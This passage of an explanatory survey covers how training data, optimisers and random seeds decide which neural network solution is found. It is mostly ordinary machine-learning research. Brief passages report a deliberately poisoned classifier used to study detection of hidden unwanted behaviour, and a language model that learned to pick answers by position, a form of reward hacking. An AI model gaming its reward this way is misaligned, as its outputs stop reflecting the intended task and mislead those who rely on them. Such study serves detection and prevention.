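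Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks found by guess and check. These networks already labelled every training image correctly, but further training almost always improved their test accuracy. Making the networks wider helped SGD but had little effect on guess and check. Making them deeper hurt guess and check, and either hurt SGD or did not help it. They concluded that the benefit of width came from SGD and the harm from depth came from the architecture, at least with so few examples.

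Guessing networks at random is practical only for small training sets, because the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of images. Random labels for 16 images in two classes are all correct about once in 65,536 tries. For 32 images it takes about 4.3 billion tries, and for 30 images in ten classes about 10³⁰. Random networks may get every label right more or less often than random labels do, but guessing soon takes too many tries either way.

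### The Wang–Landau algorithm

Physicists can measure volumes too small to find by random guessing. Ten coins, for example, can show five heads in 252 ways but ten heads in only one. If we keep turning over randomly chosen coins, we will rarely see ten heads. But we can reject many of the moves that lead to common counts, and adjust the rejection rates until every count appears equally often. We can then calculate the 252-to-1 ratio from those rates.

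The Wang–Landau algorithm makes this adjustment automatically. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, apply it to networks whose weights are all either −1 or 1. They sort the networks into bins by training accuracy and test accuracy, and estimate g, the relative number of networks in each bin. Every estimate starts at 1, and the program then repeats these steps:

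1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (three to nine in most of their runs).
2. Compute the training and test accuracy of the changed network to find its bin.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old bin)/g(new bin), or always if this ratio is above 1. If the estimates are 1,000 for the old bin and 4,000 for the new one, the chance is 25%.
4. Record a visit to the current bin and multiply its g by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718. This makes later visits to that bin less likely.
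5. When the visits are spread almost evenly over the bins, reset the visit counts and replace f with its square root.

The corrections get finer as f approaches 1. Pakman and colleagues stopped after halving the natural logarithm of f 17 times from its starting value of 1. They also split the range of accuracies into overlapping parts, ran a separate random walk in each, and swapped networks between neighbouring walks. With 300 or 600 training images, a run took between 274 and 645 hours.

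The algorithm uses the test labels to sort networks into bins, so it is useful for measurement but is not a practical way to train a network.

### From opposite results to a dependence on data

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) had already used the algorithm on a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. Among the networks with zero training error or very low loss, the most common test accuracies were very high, and they rose with depth.

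Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this to four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; journal version 2026). Entropy here means the logarithm of the volume. They combined Wang–Landau sampling with molecular dynamics, which moves the parameters like particles in a simulation. At low training loss, the typical network generally did better on new data than the networks SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

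Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained why this result contradicted Peleg and Hein's. They measured three architectures, with about 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights, on all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. For each dataset size, they compared the most common test accuracy among networks with zero training error to the test accuracy reached by gradient descent adapted to binary weights. The table gives percentages for the base architecture.

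| Dataset | Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 |

The random networks also became more alike in average test accuracy as the data grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

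But the gap between the random networks and those trained by gradient descent did not close, and it did not always shrink. With the deeper architecture on MNIST, it grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Even with the base architecture, the random networks' error rate on MNIST was 1.7 times that of gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

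These experiments also end before random networks catch up with SGD. With 600 MNIST images and the base architecture, random networks were still 13.5 points behind, whereas Yang and colleagues, who used larger datasets, often found them level with SGD or ahead. More data may explain the rest of the difference, but so may the networks and training methods, which also differed between the two studies.

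Binary weights made the counting possible, but most practical networks have continuous weights and far more parameters, and are trained on far more data. Pakman and colleagues also counted only networks whose test accuracy fell within a 10-point-wide window around the peak, so they did not measure how many had extremely low accuracy. The counts fell quickly towards the edges of the window, which suggests that such networks are very rare.

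Gradient descent does not always find a better solution than the typical one either. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it predicts well on new data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a follow-up to the work of Yang and colleagues, attributes this delay to gradient-based optimisers settling too quickly and getting trapped in poor minima.

### Why bad solutions become rare

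More data should improve the typical solution. A classifier with error rate E labels all n independent random examples correctly with probability (1 − E)ⁿ, so each new example eliminates a larger share of the bad classifiers than of the good ones.

Suppose one parameter setting in a million has an error rate of 1% and all the others have 50%. After 20 examples, we expect about 54% of the volume that fits them all to be bad. After 40 examples, we expect about one part in 740,000 to be bad.

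Martinetz and Martinetz (2023), in *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, turn this into a theorem. They call a solution bad if its error rate is at least ε above the lowest the architecture can achieve. Averaged over random training sets, the volume of bad solutions divided by the volume of all solutions is at most

(1/g) · e^(−εn/2)

Here g is the share of all parameter settings, before any training data is used, with error rates within ε/2 of the lowest. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so a larger network need not have a larger share of bad solutions. But g can be so small that the bound is useless without enough data. If g is one in a million and ε = 0.1, then with fewer than 277 examples the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out.

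The theorem divides one average by another, and the result is not the average share of bad solutions across training sets. To bound that average, Martinetz and Martinetz assume that the share is not negatively correlated with the total volume of solutions. They do not prove this in general, but it held in their experiments with two-class problems. With 30 examples from two overlapping normal distributions in ten dimensions, over 75% of the random networks that fit the examples had error rates below 20%, both for a network with 120 weights and for one with 1,200.

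Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, avoid the correlation assumption. They assume instead that a narrow teacher network generates the labels. Let p be the probability that a random, wider student network gives the same labels as the teacher on all inputs from the data distribution, except on a set of probability zero. If the number of training examples is larger than

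(ln(1/p) + 6·ln(2/δ)) / ε

then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, less than a share δ of the students that fit have error rates of ε or more. For a fixed ε, the guaranteed δ shrinks exponentially as examples are added.

The proof treats guess and check as choosing from a list of random networks written down before seeing any data. The list needs about 1/p networks to include one that matches the teacher. Guess and check stops at that network or earlier, so it effectively chooses from about 1/p functions. By a standard argument, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

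A wide student can match a narrow teacher in many ways. With one hidden layer and no biases, the student matches whenever a few of its neurons copy the teacher's and the rest have output weights of zero. The input weights of the rest can then take any value, so p is larger than we would expect from counting all the weights.

For example, suppose the teacher has 3 hidden neurons, the student has 1,000, both have 100 inputs, and each weight can take one of 16 values, including zero. The student has 101,000 weights, but only 1,300 of them need particular values, so p is at least 16⁻¹³⁰⁰. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 36,400 examples are enough. If all 101,000 weights needed particular values, the same formula would give about 2.8 million.

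Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a version for two-layer networks with continuous weights, using an assumption about the margin instead of restricting the weights to a limited set of values. All these theorems apply to solutions drawn at random. Gradient descent may favour some regions of the solution set, but Martinetz and Martinetz point out that it would need an exponentially strong bias towards bad solutions to keep finding them once they are rare.

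### The volume around one trained network

Researchers can't count all the solutions for a language model, but they can estimate the volume of the region around a single trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) move away from the trained parameters in a random direction until the average difference between the network's predictions and the original ones exceeds a set threshold. If the distance in that direction is r and the network has N parameters, the local volume is proportional to the average of rᴺ over all directions.

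A few long directions dominate this average. With a million parameters, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. A random sample almost certainly misses the longest directions and gives an estimate that is far too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling more often in directions where the predictions change slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They identify these directions from quantities that the optimiser Adam already stores.

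By one estimate, a random draw from the starting distribution would land in the neighbourhood of the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model, with probability about one in 10^360,000,000. This does not show that good language models are rare among those that fit the data, because networks outside this neighbourhood may also be good, and bad networks that fit the data may fill even less volume.

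Comparing networks is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by adding a term to its loss that encouraged poor performance on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller local volume. The difference in volume was measurable even on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. Scherlis and Belrose hope such estimates can eventually help detect hidden unwanted behaviour, but they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

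### Accurate on average, unsafe throughout

All these studies define a good solution by its average accuracy on data like the training data. By this definition, every network in a set can be good and still have a bad worst case. For example, if each network gave a harmful answer to exactly one of a billion equally likely inputs, a different one for each network, every network would still be 99.9999999% accurate.

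The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues is little help with failures this rare. In the example with 1,000 neurons, lowering ε from 0.1 to one in a billion raises the required number of examples from 36,400 to about 3.6 trillion. Even then, the theorem limits only the total probability of the inputs on which a network errs. It doesn't limit errors outside the data distribution's support, because two networks count as equivalent if they agree on that distribution.

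Off the support, a bad worst case can be typical. Consider a model with 101 inputs:

f(x) = x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + w₁₀₁x₁₀₁

Suppose the correct output is x₁, and the other 100 inputs are zero in all the training data. Every choice of weights on those 100 inputs fits the training data perfectly. If we draw these weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the largest error when every input lies between −1 and 1 is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum is about 80 on average, and the chance that it is below 50 is less than one in a million. Nearly every solution therefore has a large worst error, because the small effects of the weights add up. In the earlier u-v-w network, which had only one free weight, a random draw from the same distribution almost never gave an extreme output.

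Training doesn't necessarily produce one of these typical solutions. Plain gradient descent never changes the free weights, so if they start with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest error is only about 0.8.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found the same mechanism in image classifiers. They studied Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many randomly drawn networks. Networks that fit the data better are more likely to be drawn, so this is a softer version of guess and check. In the sampled networks, the first-layer weights attached to MNIST's permanently black edge pixels were random, whereas standard training with a weight penalty drove them close to zero. Noise in the edge pixels disturbed the Bayesian predictions much more than those of the network trained the standard way.

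On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a Bayesian ResNet-20 beat standard training by over 5 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for standard training. These are still average accuracies, but they show that the method with the better average on familiar data can do much worse than the other on unfamiliar data. Izmailov and colleagues improved the Bayesian networks' accuracy on altered images by drawing the first-layer weights from a distribution with little variance in directions in which the training images do not vary.

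## Experiments that steer training to a chosen solution

Random draws rarely produce an unusual network, but researchers can steer training towards one by changing the starting parameters, adding examples or adding a term to the loss. In some experiments, they try to produce networks that fit the training data but do badly on new data. In others, they collect several networks that rely on different features of the input, so that they can use a few extra labels to pick the right one.

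### Adding images with random labels

Networks can memorise almost any labels, so bad solutions are easy to build. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that standard image classifiers easily fit random labels, even when the images are pure noise.

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) steered training to different solutions for the same data by adding randomly labelled images. They trained VGG networks, a type of image classifier, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with their true labels plus a "confusion set" of other CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and varied the size of the confusion set. All the networks fitted both sets without error, but those trained with larger confusion sets had higher test error.

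CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so about 90% of random labels are wrong. A network that fits these labels misclassifies most of the confusion images and may also misclassify similar images. These errors lie inside the support, because the confusion images come from the same source as the test images.

Neyshabur and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise the bad solutions without a test set. Measures of weight size, adjusted for the margin, rose with the test error. Sharpness, the most that a small change to the parameters can raise the training loss, predicted test error poorly.

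### Starting from memorised random labels

In the confusion-set experiment, the random labels are still there at the end of training. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, used random labels only to build a starting point:

1. Make several copies of each training image and set a random subset of the pixels in each copy to zero.
2. Give every copy a random label.
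3. Train a network on the copies, from an ordinary random start, until it gets all the labels right.
4. Use the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with their true labels.

The first three steps need only the images, so the starting point contains no information about the true labels.

Plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels from either start. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 84.8% from a random start and 56.0% from the memorised one. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four architectures and four datasets, running each setup five times. The gap in test accuracy reached 40 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and was smaller for DenseNet40.

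The second round of training changed the weights much less than training from a random start did. ResNet18's weights moved a distance equal to 21% of their final length from the memorised start, apparently just enough to correct the labels, compared with 95% from a random start. The networks trained from the memorised start also lost more accuracy when Liu and colleagues slightly altered the test images with a one-step attack.

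Three common additions to plain SGD undo most or all of the damage: a penalty on squared weights, momentum, and data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images). The table shows ResNet18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Memorised start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Weight penalty | 87.4 | 83.2 |
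| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Weight penalty and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation, which penalises complicated networks however well they fit, matters more than researchers had thought. The momentum result complicates this, because momentum does not penalise complicated networks. At the setting they used, momentum makes steps grow to as much as ten times their normal size when they keep pointing in the same direction. They mention that unusually large steps could also help plain SGD escape a bad starting point, so step size may explain part of the recovery.

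They also point out that with all three additions, the network moves much further from the memorised start, a distance 12.4 times the length of its final weights. But the weight penalty shrinks the final weights, and a ratio of 12.4 means the starting weights were at least 11 times as long as the final ones, so much of the distance may be shrinkage. The recovery in test accuracy is better evidence that the network escaped the memorised start.

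Later work supports the finding that a network's starting point can have lasting effects. *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features* (2024) describes networks that were pretrained with 10% of the labels wrong and did not return to simple decision boundaries with further training. They relied on different features from normally trained networks but had similarly high accuracy on unseen data, so accuracy on an ordinary test set would not have revealed the difference.

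Theory does not guarantee that a weight penalty will rescue a bad start. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) counts the regions of parameter space with bad local minima, where small downhill steps get stuck although a lower penalised loss exists elsewhere. For n examples with d input coordinates, such regions became rare only around a width of

4 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

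where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 100 examples with ten coordinates, this is almost 8 trillion neurons. Practical networks are far narrower, so this result cannot explain why the penalty worked for ResNet18.

### What deliberately bad solutions show about ordinary training

These experiments are little evidence of how often ordinary training fails, because people who want a useful classifier don't train it on random labels first. The full training recipe eliminated the effect, and the sampling studies suggest that very bad solutions become rare as the amount of training data grows.

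The experiments show that perfect training accuracy does not guarantee good test accuracy, even among networks that SGD reaches by itself. Ordinary training also leaves some behaviour undetermined, since D'Amour and colleagues found differences between trained models under stress tests in every application they studied. Many developers now start from pretrained weights, so how those weights were trained could matter in the same way.

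The random-label method may not carry over to large language models. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), an LSTM (a network that processes sequences) lacked the capacity to memorise all of its random labels. Large language models cannot memorise their whole training text either, though they could probably memorise a small fine-tuning dataset.

### Training networks to disagree

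Suppose every labelled photograph of a cow has grass in the background and every labelled photograph of a camel has sand. A classifier could fit these photographs perfectly by using either the animal or the background. Ordinary training returns only one classifier, and it may be one that uses the background.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2023), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method called DivDis that looks for both. It needs some unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the classifier, including some cows on sand or camels on grass. The network has shared layers followed by several output layers, called heads, and each head makes its own prediction. Training minimises

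Σ fit(i) + λ₁ · Σ MI(i, j) + λ₂ · Σ balance(i)

The first term is head i's cross-entropy loss on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between the predictions of heads i and j on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer helps predict the other's and is zero when the two are statistically independent. The third keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that no head can minimise the second term by always answering "cow".

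A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head whose predictions match the most of these labels. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments.

A head that always gives the opposite of the background classifier's answer is not independent of it, and is no use because it relies on the same feature. A rival method, D-BAT, however, trains a second network to disagree with the first on every unlabelled image. Which method works better depends on the unlabelled images. The table compares the animal classifier with the background classifier, assuming equal numbers of cows and camels.

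| Unlabelled images | Mutual information | Share on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally often | 0 | 50% |
| Only cows on sand and camels on grass | 0.69 | 100% |
| Only cows on grass and camels on sand | 0.69 | 0% |

DivDis favours this pair of classifiers in the first row, and D-BAT favours it in the second. Neither method can separate the two classifiers in the third row, where the unlabelled images have the same pairings as the labelled ones.

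### How much a few labels can gain

Lee and colleagues first tried DivDis on points in a plane, with 20 heads, each a linear classifier. Together, the heads covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted the labelled points.

A harder test of DivDis used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds. The labelled data included only birds on matching backgrounds, and the score was accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, while a pair of independently trained networks reached 34.8%. Using extra labels to choose between the independent networks raised their score only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to classify images by the bird.

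In another dataset, each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and in the training data zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. On new combinations, an ordinarily trained network classified the photograph no better than chance, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. One well-chosen label was enough to identify the better head.

DivDis also worked on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours. With about 456,000 labelled images, it reached 90.4% accuracy on images from a new hospital. The best of the five other methods that used unlabelled images reached 86.7%.

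A few labels are enough because they are used only to choose between a few candidates. When two heads disagree on an image with two possible labels, exactly one head is right. If the better head is right on 90% of such images, choosing the head that matches one randomly chosen label gives the wrong head 10% of the time, and choosing the head that matches the majority of five labels gives the wrong head less than 1% of the time. On Waterbirds and a dataset of faces, DivDis with four labels beat two methods that used 128 labels for further training.

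### Training networks to use different features

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train networks to respond differently to small changes in the training inputs. For each input, they compute each network's input gradient, a list of how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. They add a penalty for every pair of networks, equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles, and small random changes to the input then affect the two outputs independently.

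This penalty has trivial solutions. If x₂ is zero in all realistic data, the functions f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and g(x) = x₁ − x₂ give identical answers on every realistic input, even though their gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles. On images, the penalty alone produced networks that each relied on one or a few isolated pixels.

To avoid this, Teney and colleagues use unlabelled images to estimate the directions in which realistic images vary, then penalise the squared length of the part of each gradient that points outside those directions. For f and g, this squared length is 1. In the earlier network u·v·x₁ + w·x₂, with data only along the x₁ axis, the penalty would be w². It would push w to zero without disturbing the fit, whereas a penalty on all the weights would disturb it.

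That would remove this network's freedom to vary outside the support of the training data, but the method does not do so in general. It constrains gradients only at the training inputs, so the coefficient a in the earlier term a·max(0, x − 2) can still take any value.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small images, any one of which was enough to predict the label. They measured accuracy on four test sets, each with a different image as the only informative one. Ordinary training produced a network that used only the handwritten digit. It scored 99.8% on the test set where the digit was informative and about 50%, which is chance, on the other three.

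| Method | Average accuracy of the best network for each test set |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.5% |
| Different-gradient penalty, 8 networks | 63.0% |
| Different-gradient penalty, 1,024 networks | 71.9% |
| Both penalties, 8 networks | 76.2% |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning and combining networks | 85.4% |
| Training directly on data like each test set | 85.5% |

Four networks were enough to find features of all four images. The method worked well with up to 24 networks but failed with more, which matches the paper's estimate that realistic collages vary in about 24 independent directions.

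On Camelyon17, the best of 12 linear classifiers trained on an existing network's features reached 82.5% accuracy on the new hospital, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. The existing network had therefore learned useful features that its final layer did not use. The gains were smaller on yes-or-no questions about pictures. With 16 networks, the best accuracy on questions with unusual answers rose from 67.3% to 71.5%.

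All these scores depend on someone being able to identify the best network. On Camelyon17, choosing by accuracy on data like the training data did not find it, but choosing with labels for 1% of the new hospital's images (fewer than 1,000 images) would have worked almost perfectly.

### When forced disagreement fails

Networks can disagree in many ways without any of them being accurate. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves that for n test inputs with two possible labels, 2n − 1 classifiers can fit the training data, agree pairwise on at most half of the test inputs, and each be right on at most half. For example, if the right answers to two inputs are yes and yes, the three classifiers could answer no-no, no-yes and yes-no. If every candidate is this inaccurate, extra labels cannot help to select a good one.

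DivDis and D-BAT succeed because the architecture and pretraining already favour some solutions over others. When Benoit and colleagues switched from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. Changing the mix of unlabelled images lowered accuracy by up to 30 points.

The best architecture also depended on the unlabelled images. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18. With the same labelled data but a different unlabelled set, the simple network fell to 55.4% and ResNet18 rose to 77.0%.

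Increasing the number of networks from two to five did not improve D-BAT's score on Waterbirds, which stayed at 57.1%. This is consistent with the collage results, because the collages were designed to contain four separate cues, while Waterbirds has two obvious ones.

Even when training reaches the chosen solution, the choice holds only in the regions that the extra data cover, and none of these experiments bounds the worst output of the selected network.

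### Large pretrained models and newer uses

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to reward models, which learn to score a chatbot's answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. People want different things, so the same choices can support several scoring rules. The method, HyRe, adds 100 heads to a reward model with 2 billion parameters, increasing its size by 0.03%.

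In HyRe, each head adds the output of a fixed random network to its own, which helps to keep the heads different without a term that rewards disagreement. A user then labels a few examples, and each head gets a weight proportional to e^(−mistakes), so a head with one mistake counts about 7.4 times as much as a head with three.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The weights for the last row were chosen using the test answers, so that row is an upper limit.

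| Version | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Heads with equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 example per task | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 examples per task | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 examples per task | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best possible weights | 93.1% | 97.2% |

Researchers can therefore still use a few labels to choose among solutions in much larger models, but the gains here are far smaller than on Waterbirds. On four other datasets, where the inputs changed but people's preferences stayed the same, HyRe did no better than weighting the heads equally. Its developers suspect that none of the heads had learned the right behaviour, and they have no general guarantee that the heads will stay different. The right solution must still be among the candidates to begin with, as Benoit and colleagues found earlier.

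Researchers have also used ambiguous training data to steer a language model towards an unwanted solution. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer to every multiple-choice question in the biased training set was option A. The reward was correct on every question, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

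More data of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses artificial data to compare adding more examples with using more varied sources. Raising a measure of variety from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the accuracy of selecting the right features from 20% to 100%, the largest gain of any change tested. Increasing the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 also helped, but made little difference once the sources were varied enough.

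*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a similar approach to agents that learn by trial and error in game-like levels. An agent may learn an unintended goal that earns full reward on the usual levels. Minimax regret directs training towards levels where the agent scores furthest below the best possible score, which can include levels where the intended and unintended goals require different actions. Developers do not need to know these levels in advance, but they must be able to train on them once they are found, with a reward that reliably favours the intended goal. If no such level is available before deployment, the method cannot separate the two goals.

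## Experiments that repeat training with only the random seed changed

Training a network again with a different random seed produces a different network, even if developers aren't trying to change its behavior. Researchers use this to measure how much the result of ordinary training depends on chance. They train many copies with different seeds, keeping the data, architecture and settings fixed, and compare them on two kinds of test. One uses inputs from the same source as the training data, and the other uses changed inputs, such as blurred photographs or images from a new camera.

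The spread between the copies matters more here than their average. Suppose three networks all score 90% on familiar images. If they all score 70% on blurred ones, they share a weakness, and retraining with another seed is unlikely to help. If they score 85%, 70% and 55%, the average is still 70%, but how well a network handles blur depends on its seed, because the training data did not determine it.

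Very small differences are enough to produce a different network. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to as much variation between runs as changing all the random choices. Jordan (2023) repeated the experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* and got the same result, although the result depended on how long training lasted.

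### Fifty copies of an image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images, varying the seed and the method of setting the new starting weights. They tested all the copies on heavily corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

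| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the accuracies roughly follow a normal distribution, we would expect the best and worst of 50 ResNet-50 copies to differ by about half a percentage point on ordinary images and 11 points on pixelated ones. Each corrupted test set has 50,000 images, so chance differences on individual images would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points.

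D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on any of the corruptions, or between its accuracy on one corruption and on another. BiT, which was pretrained on more data than ResNet-50, was more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied, and they varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed.

The copies had similar accuracies on ObjectNet but often gave different answers. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images on average, compared with 25% of the ordinary ImageNet images from the same classes.

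### Medical images from a new camera

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies that differed only in their random starting weights. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and one of the tests used photographs from a fifth.

They measured how often a network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. This rate varied more between copies on the fifth camera than on the ordinary test set. Part of the reason could have been that only 287 images came from the fifth camera, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set. A statistical test that allowed for these sizes still found a difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007).

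Two of the copies also gave probabilities that matched the true frequency of disease about equally well on each of the four familiar cameras, but they differed clearly on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth camera would therefore get different risk estimates depending on which copy it received, and tests on the familiar cameras would not have revealed this difference.

The evidence from a second medical network, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies on four skin types and describe the results as exploratory. Accuracy varied between copies by more than chance would predict for one skin type (p = 0.03), but not for the other three. With four independent tests, chance alone would give at least one result this strong about 11% of the time.

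### How much of the variation is noise?

Jordan argues that much of the variation between runs is harmless. In the main experiment, Jordan trained a nine-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, each time with a different seed. After 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart.

To find out whether some of these networks were really better, Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second. Choosing a seed by its test score would therefore gain almost nothing on new images.

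The variation looks like the result of many separate coin flips. Each test image i has its own error rate εᵢ, the share of runs that get it wrong. If an error on one image makes errors on the others no more or less likely, the variance of the test error for n images is

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The excess gives an estimate of the real differences in quality between the networks, which is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points, with these rounded numbers. Jordan gives 0.033. On an unlimited supply of familiar images, almost all the networks would therefore have nearly the same accuracy.

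Jordan also explains why the coin flips occur. Over many runs, the share of networks that assign a label to a group of images roughly matches the share of those images for which the label is right. Suppose there are two classes, a fraction q of the images in a group are cats, and a fraction q of the networks label each image "cat". The average error rate is then 2q(1 − q), and the coin-flip variance for each image is half that, q(1 − q). The variance of the test error is therefore about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, this gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. The formula closely predicted the variation in test error between runs on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10.

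On changed inputs, however, accuracy varied between runs by more than chance would predict. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of an 18-layer network on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their accuracy after removing the variation expected by chance. It was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary images and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, one of three test sets that differed substantially from the training data. In a typical batch of 50 runs, the best and worst networks would differ by more than a point on the sketches. Jordan does not know why this happens, but D'Amour and colleagues also found that accuracy varied about as much as chance would predict on ordinary ImageNet images and more on ObjectNet.

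### Accuracy on the line

Other experiments suggest that a model's accuracy on changed data is highly predictable from its accuracy on familiar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. It plotted each model's two accuracies against each other, using a scale that stretches the values near 0% and 100%. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line.

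One experiment tested 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-10.2, a later imitation of that dataset. A line relating the models' accuracy on the two datasets accounted for 99.7% of the variance, and a similar line for satellite images from later years accounted for 98.4%. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of data moved a model along the line but rarely away from it.

These results are compatible with large differences between seeds, because the models covered a wide range of accuracies. If accuracy on the changed data has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, a line that accounts for 99% of the variance leaves a standard deviation of 1 point around it, so copies with the same ordinary accuracy could differ by several points. The line is useful for predicting how much a clearly better model will gain, but much less useful for choosing between near-equal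 copies.

Under some changes in the data, there is no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset, networks with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue from a new one. The differences remained large after Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, so they did not come from the seed alone. Strong data augmentation reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship.

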